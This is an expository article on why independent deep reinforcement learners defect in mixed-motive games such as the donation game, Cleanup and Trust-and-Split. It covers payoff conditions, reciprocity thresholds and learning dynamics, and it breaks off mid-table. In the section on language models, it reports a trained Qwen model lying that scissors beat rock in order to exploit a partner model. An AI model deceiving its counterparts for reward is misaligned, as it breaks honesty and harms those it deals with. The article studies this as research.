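# Why independent deep reinforcement learners converge to defection in mixed-motive games

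## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what counts as defection

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more. When several agents with partly conflicting interests learn this way at once, each for its own reward, they often settle on an outcome that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained groups of agents on Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Groups whose members were each rewarded for their own apples ended with a return of zero, compared with about 970 for groups whose members all received the group's total.

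### The payoffs

The smallest game of this kind has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Both receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector T (the temptation). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count the game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

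1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. Under greed, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Under fear, a player defects to avoid the loss from cooperating with a defector. The stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear, because defecting against a cooperator brings no gain. Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better to cooperate with a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both, so defection is the better reply whatever a player believes about the other. Trust would be enough to solve a stag hunt, but it does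 not remove greed in the other two games.

When the two players face different payoffs, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the same inequalities to each player separately. Larger groups need a different comparison. Guo and colleagues require that universal cooperation give a higher payoff than either universal defection or cooperating alone. They also require that defecting give an individual a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows this with two curves, which plot one more agent's payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of others who cooperate. Wherever the defection curve is higher, a single agent gains by switching to defection.

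The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

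| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

So R = 2, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, and all four conditions hold. Defecting raises the player's own payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other does, so greed and fear are equally strong. It also lowers the other player's payoff by 3. Each defection therefore reduces the pair's combined payoff by 2, from 4 to 2 and then to 0.

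A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. A best response is the policy that earns a player the most when the other players' policies are fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. The donation game, when played once, has a single Nash equilibrium, which is mutual defection.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

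The situation changes when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward one round away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two rounds away counts γ² times as much.

Much of the theory is limited to memory-one strategies, which depend on just the previous round. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows four standard strategies in that form, with the player's own last action first and the other player's second (C for cooperate, D for defect).

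| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until a defection occurs and then always defects. For a player who remembers only one round, this means cooperating only after mutual cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if the other player cooperated and switches if the other player defected.

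These strategies respond differently to a single mistake. Suppose two players with the same strategy are cooperating and one defects by accident. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting from then on, averaging 1 each per round in the donation game. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, then both return to cooperation.

Wolfe and Plotkin measure this conditional behaviour with a single number, the degree of reciprocity. It is the probability that a player cooperates after the other player cooperates, minus the probability that they cooperate after the other player defects. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always-defect and always-cooperate, because neither of those strategies responds to what the other player does.

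Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. When two grim-trigger players cooperate in the donation game, each receives 2 per round, worth 2/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects receives 3 once and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, or equivalently γ ≥ 1/3. Under that condition, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if neither player cares about the other.

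The folk theorem generalises the calculation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates it for learning agents. In this version, take any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. Under mild technical conditions, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs once γ is close enough to 1. A player of the donation game can always secure 0 by defecting, so payoffs of 2 each qualify. So do averages of 0.5 and 2.5, which result when one player cooperates every round and the other only every second round, with the threat of lasting defection keeping both to the arrangement. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every value of γ, because a player who cooperates with a partner who always defects loses 1 each time and gains nothing.

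If agents are patient enough, repetition turns a great many outcomes into equilibria, so we learn very little from hearing that two agents "reached an equilibrium". Wolfe and Plotkin stress that equilibrium analysis cannot determine which one a population will reach. That depends on how the agents learn and where they start. Each outcome has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends there. The outcome also depends on memory. Garrido-Merchán notes that policies that ignore the history of play can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the agents are.

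### How an independent learner updates

An independent learner, also called a naive learner, learns only from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. It may learn by estimating how good each action is or by adjusting its policy directly.

Q-learning is the standard example of the first approach. The agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes action a after observing o. Having taken the action, received reward r and observed o′, it corrects the estimate:

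Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α fixes how much of the gap the agent closes at each step. To choose an action, the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it acts at random.

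In one step of the repeated donation game, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent defects after a round in which both players cooperated. The other player cooperates again, so the agent receives 3. If its estimate for defecting in that situation was 10, and its best estimate for the new situation is 8, then the updated estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2. The stored value therefore rises from 10 to 10.02, one of the very many small updates that make up learning.

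A Q-learner with a one-round memory needs to store only eight values, one for each of two actions in each of four situations. Its preferred actions in those situations define one of 16 memory-one strategies, which include always-defect and tit-for-tat. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, draw on earlier proofs that only three pairings can be Nash equilibria in this setting: both agents playing always-defect, both playing grim trigger, or both playing win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is excluded because the equilibrium condition must hold after every possible previous round, including rounds that come about only by accident. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, explain that against a tit-for-tat partner, a sufficiently patient agent does best to always cooperate, even just after the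 partner has defected, while an impatient one does best to always defect, so neither does best by playing tit-for-tat.

Larger games have too many possible observations to list Q-values in a table, so Leibo and colleagues use a deep Q-network. This neural network estimates Q from an image of the agent's surroundings and trains on a store of recent experience.

Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates of individual actions and change the policy's parameters, written θ. Let V¹(θ¹, θ²) be the discounted return that agent 1 can expect, given its own parameters and those of agent 2. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define the naive learner's step as

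θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²)

where δ is the step size and the gradient ∇ is taken over θ¹ only. It points in the direction in which agent 1's own return rises fastest while agent 2 stays as it is. The agent has no formula for V¹, so it estimates the gradient from the rounds it has played:

∇V¹ ≈ Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to the action taken at step t in state sₜ, Rₜ is the discounted return from that step onwards, and b(sₜ) is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return in that state (unrelated to the benefit b in the donation game). Actions followed by a return above the baseline become more likely, and the others less likely.

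An agent with one parameter, θ = 0, starts a single round of the donation game with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. The baseline is 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the agent defects against a cooperator, it receives 3, which is 2 above the baseline, and its probability of cooperating drops to about 0.475. If it cooperates with the same partner, it receives 2, which is only 1 above the baseline, and the probability rises to about 0.512. A partner's cooperation thus reinforces whichever action the agent took. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup runs, refines this kind of update by limiting how far the policy can move at once.

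Neither rule has a term for the other agent's reward or for what that agent will learn from the encounter. The other agent's behaviour affects learning only through the rewards and observations it produces. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning.

### Defection where no action bears the name

In the donation game, an observer can count defections. Cleanup is a Markov game, a game played over many steps in which the agents' joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. Its agents usually see only part of the state. In the grid-worlds of Leibo and colleagues, an agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. Cooperation and defection describe an agent's whole policy rather than any one of these actions, and are often a matter of degree.

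Researchers therefore begin with a behavioural measure. In Gathering, a game from Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and an agent hit twice by the other's beam is removed for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward and is useful only because it leaves the shooter alone with the apples, so the measure is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both agents were in play. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a second threshold count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

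To find out whether these policies pose a dilemma, the researcher draws policies from the two sets, plays them against each other for an episode, records what each earned, and repeats until the averages settle. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting ones give P, and the mixed pairings give S and T. These averages form an empirical payoff table to which the four inequalities apply directly, so the dilemma is, in Garrido-Merchán's phrase, "not assumed but measured". Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies whose payoffs satisfy those inequalities from at least one starting state.

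Guo and colleagues adapt the method to groups. They take their cooperators from agents trained on common reward, where everyone receives the group's total, and their defectors from agents trained on individual reward. They then mix the two kinds in different proportions over 30 episodes and draw a Schelling diagram from the average returns. They measure behaviour in Cleanup by the number of water tiles cleaned. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, they count the apples still on the map.

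Such measures are needed because a group's return can be low when its members are selfish or when they have not yet learned to play. But the measures can also mislead, since an agent that never picks an apple looks perfectly restrained by the Harvest count. Guo and colleagues warn that strongly altruistic agents may behave this way. It is safer to consider the behaviour and the return together.

Although the payoff table resembles the donation game, it compares only the policies that someone trained and put into it. A table with one cooperative and one defecting policy leaves out any policy that cooperates with cooperators and retaliates against the rest. If the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, the defecting policy earns more than the cooperative one against either of the two. The table cannot show whether defection is also the best response in the full game, where an agent could adapt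 to the other's behavior, as tit-for-tat does.

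## Why each agent's own update favours defection

### A single round

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the two agents cooperate in one round of the donation game. Agent 1's expected payoff is 3x₂ − x₁. The slope of this payoff in x₁ is −1 (−c in general) for any x₂, so agent 1 always gains by cooperating less.

Individual updates can still favour cooperation, as the one-parameter agent in the previous section showed. But that agent's updates towards defection are larger. They follow rewards of 3 or −1, which are 2 away from its baseline, while its updates towards cooperation follow rewards of 2 or 0, which are only 1 away. When both agents cooperate half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, so the average update favours defection. It lowers the agent's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to about 0.494, and after roughly 130 such updates the probability is down to 0.1.

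### Repeated rounds and the threshold c/b

In a repeated game, an agent's cooperation today can also affect what its partner does tomorrow. Wolfe and Plotkin work out when this effect is large enough to matter. Their agents use reactive strategies, defined by two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. The degree of reciprocity is r = p − q. Payoffs are averaged over infinitely many rounds, without discounting.

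Now let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which each agent cooperates. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability higher by r₂ after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Agent 1's average payoff is bx₂ − cx₁. Substituting for x₂ gives

π₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Agent 1 has no influence over the first term. In the second, each extra unit of cooperation lowers its payoff by c and leads its partner to return r₂ units of cooperation, worth b each. Cooperating more therefore raises agent 1's payoff only if br₂ is greater than c.

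Agent 1 controls x₁ through p₁ and q₁. Solving for x₁ and differentiating gives the two components of its gradient:

∂π₁/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The first line contains x₂ because p₁ matters only after rounds in which the partner cooperated, and the second contains 1 − x₂ because q₁ matters only after rounds in which the partner defected. The denominator accounts for the later responses that each response triggers. None of these factors can be negative, so both components take their sign from br₂ − c. Agent 1 therefore raises both probabilities if the partner's degree of reciprocity, r₂, is above c/b and lowers both if it is below. This threshold is 1/3 in the running example. Discounting raises the threshold from c/b to c/(γb) because the partner responds one round later.

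Two pairs of learners show the difference. In each pair, both agents start with the same strategy.

| Starting strategy | r | Share of rounds in which each cooperates | br − c | Each gradient component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | about +1.9 |

Both pairs start by cooperating in half of all rounds. With a step size of 0.1, the first pair moves to p = q = 0.45. After that, q falls faster than p because each agent's partner defects increasingly often. By the eleventh step, q has reached 0 and p is about 0.27. The degree of reciprocity has also risen to 0.27, but it never reached 1/3, and the two agents no longer cooperate at all. The second pair reaches p = 1 and q = 0.29 in one step and cooperates in every round from then on. The outcomes differ because each agent's behaviour depends more strongly on its partner's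 in the second pair.

### Where learning starts

Few strategies are reciprocal enough. If a co-player's p and q are independent and uniformly random, r exceeds c/b with probability (1 − c/b)²/2. This probability is 2/9 in the running example and stays below one half however large the benefit is. Two random learners both take their first step towards cooperation only if each has r above c/b, which happens about 5% of the time.

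The first update does not determine the outcome, because r changes as the agents learn. But the average update in a large random population also favours defection. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated the average gradient against uniformly random co-players for b/c = 2 and found that both components were negative for every strategy, including tit-for-tat. In their simulation, 2,500 such learners with equal learning rates all ended at always-defect, although unequal rates changed the result.

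A new neural network usually starts in a worse position than a random strategy. Its output weights are small, so it gives nearly the same probabilities whatever it observes. For example, Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, draws each starting parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the probability of cooperating typically starts between 0.475 and 0.525. If p and q both start this way, r is close to 0, and a value of 1/3 would be more than nine standard deviations from the mean.

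Agents can therefore miss cooperative equilibria. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can each be stable once both players use them, but a learner with r near 0 is in the basin of attraction of always-defect. Always-defect is also hard to leave, because the gradient against a partner that always defects is −1 in q and 0 in p. The partner never cooperates, so p is never used, and a small move towards tit-for-tat does not raise the learner's payoff.

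Other basin measurements also favour defection, though basin size depends on the game. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) finds that ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from only 27.0% of the starting points on a 21 × 21 grid in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same method ended close to the minimum possible level of cooperation. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) varies the payoffs and finds that the cooperative basin almost vanishes when mutual cooperation yields no more than taking turns at exploitation, and grows as R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, rises.

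However, always-defect has a large basin only under some processes of change. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average take up a growing share of a population. In this model, the basin of always-defect shrinks to nothing as the strategies become longer and γ approaches 1.

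The likely reason for the disagreement is that an evolving population contains many strategies at once. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains why this helps. A tit-for-tat player among defectors loses one round to each of them but gains many rounds of cooperation whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. Two independent learners have only each other, and each judges small changes to its policy against its current partner.

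The policy a Q-learner reaches also depends on where it starts. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that sufficiently optimistic initial Q-values can move a learner from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

### Early experiments with small networks

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the basin argument directly. Their agents learned memory-one strategies by policy gradient in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. A lone defector received w, and its victim lost 1.5w. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, so games lasted 20 rounds on average. Agents began as though both had just cooperated. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in these games for any w up to 20, but cooperation emerged reliably only when w was below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's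 dilemma.

The paper describes these conditions as extremely favourable to cooperation, which is true of the game length and opening state but less so of the payoffs. With w = 2, defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so an agent facing an unpredictable partner risks losing more by cooperating than it would in the donation game.

Foerster and colleagues ran a cleaner version as a baseline for LOLA, their method for agents that take each other's learning into account. Each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Adding 2 to every payoff turns this into a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible previous round, and the discount factor γ was 0.96. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners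 averaged −1.98 per round, very close to the −2 for mutual defection, while LOLA pairs averaged −1.06.

Those naive learners followed exact gradients, calculated from a formula for the expected return, and still reached mutual defection. Noisy gradient estimates therefore cannot have caused it. Learners that estimated their gradients from sampled play also averaged −1.98.

Both groups also trained larger networks on a grid-world with red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, agents trained on their own reward picked up every coin and averaged 2 points per game. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards left each other's coins alone and averaged 68. When one of each played together, the selfish agent scored 109 and the cooperative one −56, so the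 trained policies form a prisoner's dilemma.

This version provides little evidence about which equilibrium results from learning, because its agents had no memory and so could not reciprocate. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents recurrent networks, which can carry information from one step to the next, but their naive learners still picked up coins regardless of colour.

### Language models that start out cooperative

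If agents defect because new networks start near r = 0, a different starting point might prevent defection. Language models offer a way to test this, since they learn a great deal about human cooperation before anyone trains them on a game. Many cooperate from the start. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports cooperation rates of almost 100% in the prisoner's dilemma for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout when they answered without reasoning first. But in the same setting, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history in view and 25% with 80 rounds in view. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models and finds cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%.

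Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each model played against itself in games of ten rounds, and each player was rewarded only for its own results. The algorithm, multi-agent GRPO, is a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average return from other games with the same random seed. There were three games:

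- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, so that models cannot simply recall how to play it.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. They state at the same time how much they want, and if the requests exceed the supply, they share the items in proportion.
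- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins by the same rule. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Before making their requests, each agent sends one message.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In the other two games, Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The table gives average rewards per round. The middle column comes from three runs in which agents also met earlier versions of themselves.

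| Game | Both greedy | After training on own reward | Both cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 83.5 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 29.0 | 49.9 |

In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. This is striking because the agent with the losing hand would give up so little by cooperating. If both agents ask for all ten coins, they get five each. If the agent with the losing hand asks for none, it gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50. This is a donation game with b/c = 10, so generosity would benefit an agent if its partner's degree of reciprocity were only a little above 0.1.

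The game lasts only ten rounds, but its fixed length is probably not the main cause of defection, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length. A fixed length could matter because nobody can reciprocate after the last round. A selfish player should therefore defect in that round, which weakens the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

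Models that started with cooperative habits thus still ended up defecting. This rules out the simplest version of the initialisation account, in which agents defect because they start out cooperating too little. It fits the version based on reciprocity, because a model can cooperate almost all the time and still have r near 0. Against a partner that cooperates whatever happens, the gradient favours defection just as it does in a single round.

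Measurements of untrained models suggest that many are in this position. In *SODE* (2026), instruction-tuned models barely adjusted to how their partner behaved. An index of how far cooperation drops after a betrayal was 0.14 for a Gemma model and −0.28 for a Llama model, so the Llama model cooperated more after being betrayed. Reasoning models reacted much more strongly to betrayal, but they often worked out the payoffs of a single round and defected on that basis. The link to Piche and colleagues' results is indirect, because the index is not the same as r and they trained different models.

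Experiments that hold one player fixed give more direct support. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model by the same ordinary method against a fixed partner in Trust-and-Split. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the learner also came to exploit its partner. But it came to cooperate when its partner was a model trained with a learning-aware method to cooperate with cooperators and punish greed.

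Lerer and Peysakhovich had seen the same pattern in the coin game. A selfish learner exploited a partner that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with one that responded to each defection by defecting long enough to cancel the gain. In both studies only the partner changed, not the learner's algorithm or reward. The results match the threshold's prediction that an independent learner will cooperate if its partner makes cooperation more rewarding than defection.

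Reciprocity is harder to sustain when both players are learning. Hutter started two naive learners close to a reciprocal strategy, in a game that used the running example's payoffs multiplied by 10, with 10 then added. The game lasted one round, but each agent could predict the other's action towards it and respond to the prediction. At the start, the agents cooperated with about 95% probability if they predicted cooperation and 5% if they predicted defection. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates.

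The agents' own gradients caused the decline. Against a partner that reciprocates almost perfectly, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional rounds of retaliation. As each agent became less conditional, the other had less reason to cooperate with it. Wolfe and Plotkin's equations show a similar drift. When players make occasional mistakes, the gradient of two reciprocators keeps raising q until r has fallen to c/b. In the running example, that happens with p near 1 and q near 2/3, a strategy known as generous tit-for-tat. The gradient is zero at that point, so it doesn't hold the agents there. If a small disturbance makes identical learners slightly more forgiving, r drops below c/b, and p and q both start to fall. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that, for small enough learning steps, such learners never return.

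## Learning while the other agents are also learning

A Q-learner that is alone in its environment will find the best policy under fairly mild conditions. The environment must be a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent. In such a process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and these probabilities never change. Garrido-Merchán explains that if every entry in any two tables of Q-values is replaced with the expected reward plus the discount factor γ times the best value in the next state, the largest difference between the tables shrinks by at least a factor of γ. Repeating this step therefore leads to the same table from any starting point, and the actions that have the highest values in this table are optimal. Q-learning uses sampled rewards instead, but it still converges if the agent keeps trying every action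 in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable speed.

Policy gradient has a weaker guarantee. A lone agent adjusts its policy to increase a single function, its expected return, so with exact gradients and small steps it cannot cycle between policies. It can, however, stop at a policy that is only locally best.

### A moving target

With two agents, the probability that agent 1 reaches state s′ after taking action a₁ in state s depends on agent 2's policy π₂:

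Pr₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) Pr(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The sum runs over agent 2's actions, and agent 1's expected reward is averaged over them in the same way. As long as π₂ stays fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is a best response to agent 2. Once agent 2 learns, π₂ changes, and so do the transition probabilities and rewards that agent 1 experiences, even though the rules of the game stay the same. This non-stationarity violates the assumption behind both guarantees.

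The donation game shows what happens to a single estimate. Agent 1 is a Q-learner with α = 0.1 that plays separate single rounds and, for now, always defects. Agent 2 is the one-parameter policy-gradient learner from the earlier sections, which starts by cooperating half the time. The true value of defecting for agent 1 is three times agent 2's probability of cooperating.

| Round | Agent 2's probability of cooperating | True value of defecting | Agent 1's average estimate |
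|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 130 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The estimate stays too high because each update closes only a tenth of the gap, and by the next round the true value has fallen again. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the estimate jump with every reward of 0 or 3. In repeated play the errors can be larger, since each update also relies on the estimated value of the next state.

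Agent 1's estimate for cooperating is further off. It was correct at 0.5 in round 0, but agent 1 has not cooperated since, so nothing has corrected it. If agent 1 picks its higher-rated action in round 130, it will cooperate, although cooperating is now worth −0.69. A couple of bad rounds would usually correct the estimate.

### Why old experience misleads

Deep Q-networks make the problem worse because they train on stored past experience. If agent 1 learned from a random sample of all 130 rounds, it would value defecting at about 0.71, more than twice the true figure, because most of the sample would come from earlier rounds, when agent 2 cooperated more.

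Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tested two remedies in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The first weights each stored experience by the probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the experience was stored. In the example, a round from the start in which agent 2 cooperated would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and one in which it defected would get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average reward for defecting is then 0.3, which is correct. The second remedy adds the training iteration and the exploration rate to each observation as a "fingerprint", so that the network can tell early experience from late.

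The test was a StarCraft battle in which each agent controlled one soldier. Fingerprints helped a great deal when the network had no memory, while weighting helped only slightly. Recurrent networks gained less from either, partly because they could infer the stage of training from how randomly the other soldiers moved. Unmodified replay still did better than no replay, so the benefit of reusing experience outweighed the harm from its being stale.

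### What no learning rule can guarantee

The drift can also keep cleverer rules from reaching Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Naive gradient learning is uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) considered uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and respond only to the current strategies. They proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that each have just one equilibrium.

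One proof in "Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. If each player earns 1 for succeeding, the only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal probability. A small change to player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to 0.52 and leave the others at 0.5. A rule that converges in the changed game must let player 1 stay at 0.52 while the others are at 0.5. An uncoupled rule ignores the other players' payoffs, and player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also let player 1 stay at 0.52 in the original game. The same reasoning applies to the other two players. No player's rule therefore pulls its own probability back to 0.5, and without that pull the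 equilibrium cannot be stable.

Other kinds of rule can do better, within limits. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any given equilibrium in which players randomise, some gradient rule with extra internal variables can stabilise it, but every such rule fails in some other game. According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), uncoupled players with two actions each can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even to get close to equilibrium.

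Simple learners may also circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, agent 1 picks a number x to raise xy while agent 2 picks y to lower it. Both start at x = y = 1 and follow their own gradients with a step size of 0.1. After 200 steps, their distance from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 has grown from 1.4 to 3.8. With a smaller step size, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

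Convergence proofs exist for special classes of game. Some concern no-regret learners, whose average reward ends up at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the same opponents.

| Class of game | Known result |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum games | Under no-regret learning, average play over time approaches equilibrium, though the current policies may keep circling |
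| Potential games, where one function rises whenever any player gains by changing its own action | Independent policy gradient reaches a Nash equilibrium |
| Monotone games, where the pull towards equilibrium outweighs any circling | Gradient learning with a suitable step size reaches the only equilibrium |
| All games | Under no-regret learning, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player gains by switching to one fixed action |

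The one-round donation game is a potential game whose potential function is minus the number of cooperators, since switching to defection always raises a player's payoff by 1. Independent learners climb to the maximum of this function, which is at mutual defection. So in the running example, proving that the learners converge also proves that they defect, and the impossibility results cannot explain the defection.

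### The part of the drift an agent causes

Non-stationarity makes learning harder, but it does not favour defection by itself. In the worked example, agent 2's drift lowered the true values of cooperating and defecting by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 1. Agent 1's outdated estimate overstated the value of cooperating, but it would have understated that value if agent 2 had been growing more cooperative. The StarCraft agents faced the same kind of drift but shared a single reward, so they had no reason to defect on each other. Defection also appears without drift, as when the selfish learners in the previous section exploited fixed partners that always cooperated.

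The bias comes from a narrower omission. An independent learner ignores its own influence on what the other agent learns. Suppose agent 2 is about to change its parameters by Δθ², a gradient step on its own return. The size and direction of this step depend on how agent 1 behaves. The full slope of agent 1's return after the step is

dV¹/dθ¹ = ∂V¹/∂θ¹ + (∂Δθ²/∂θ¹)ᵀ ∂V¹/∂θ²

A naive learner uses only the first term. The second term multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's update by the effect of that update on agent 1's return. Methods that include this term are called opponent-shaping methods.

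The reactive strategies from the previous section show how much this term can matter. Both agents start at p = q = 0.5, where the naive gradient is −0.5 for each of agent 1's probabilities. Agent 1 now anticipates one update by agent 2 with a step size of 0.2, which moves agent 2 to p = q = 0.4.

| | p₁ (cooperate after cooperation) | q₁ (cooperate after defection) |
|---|---|---|
| First term, against the updated agent 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
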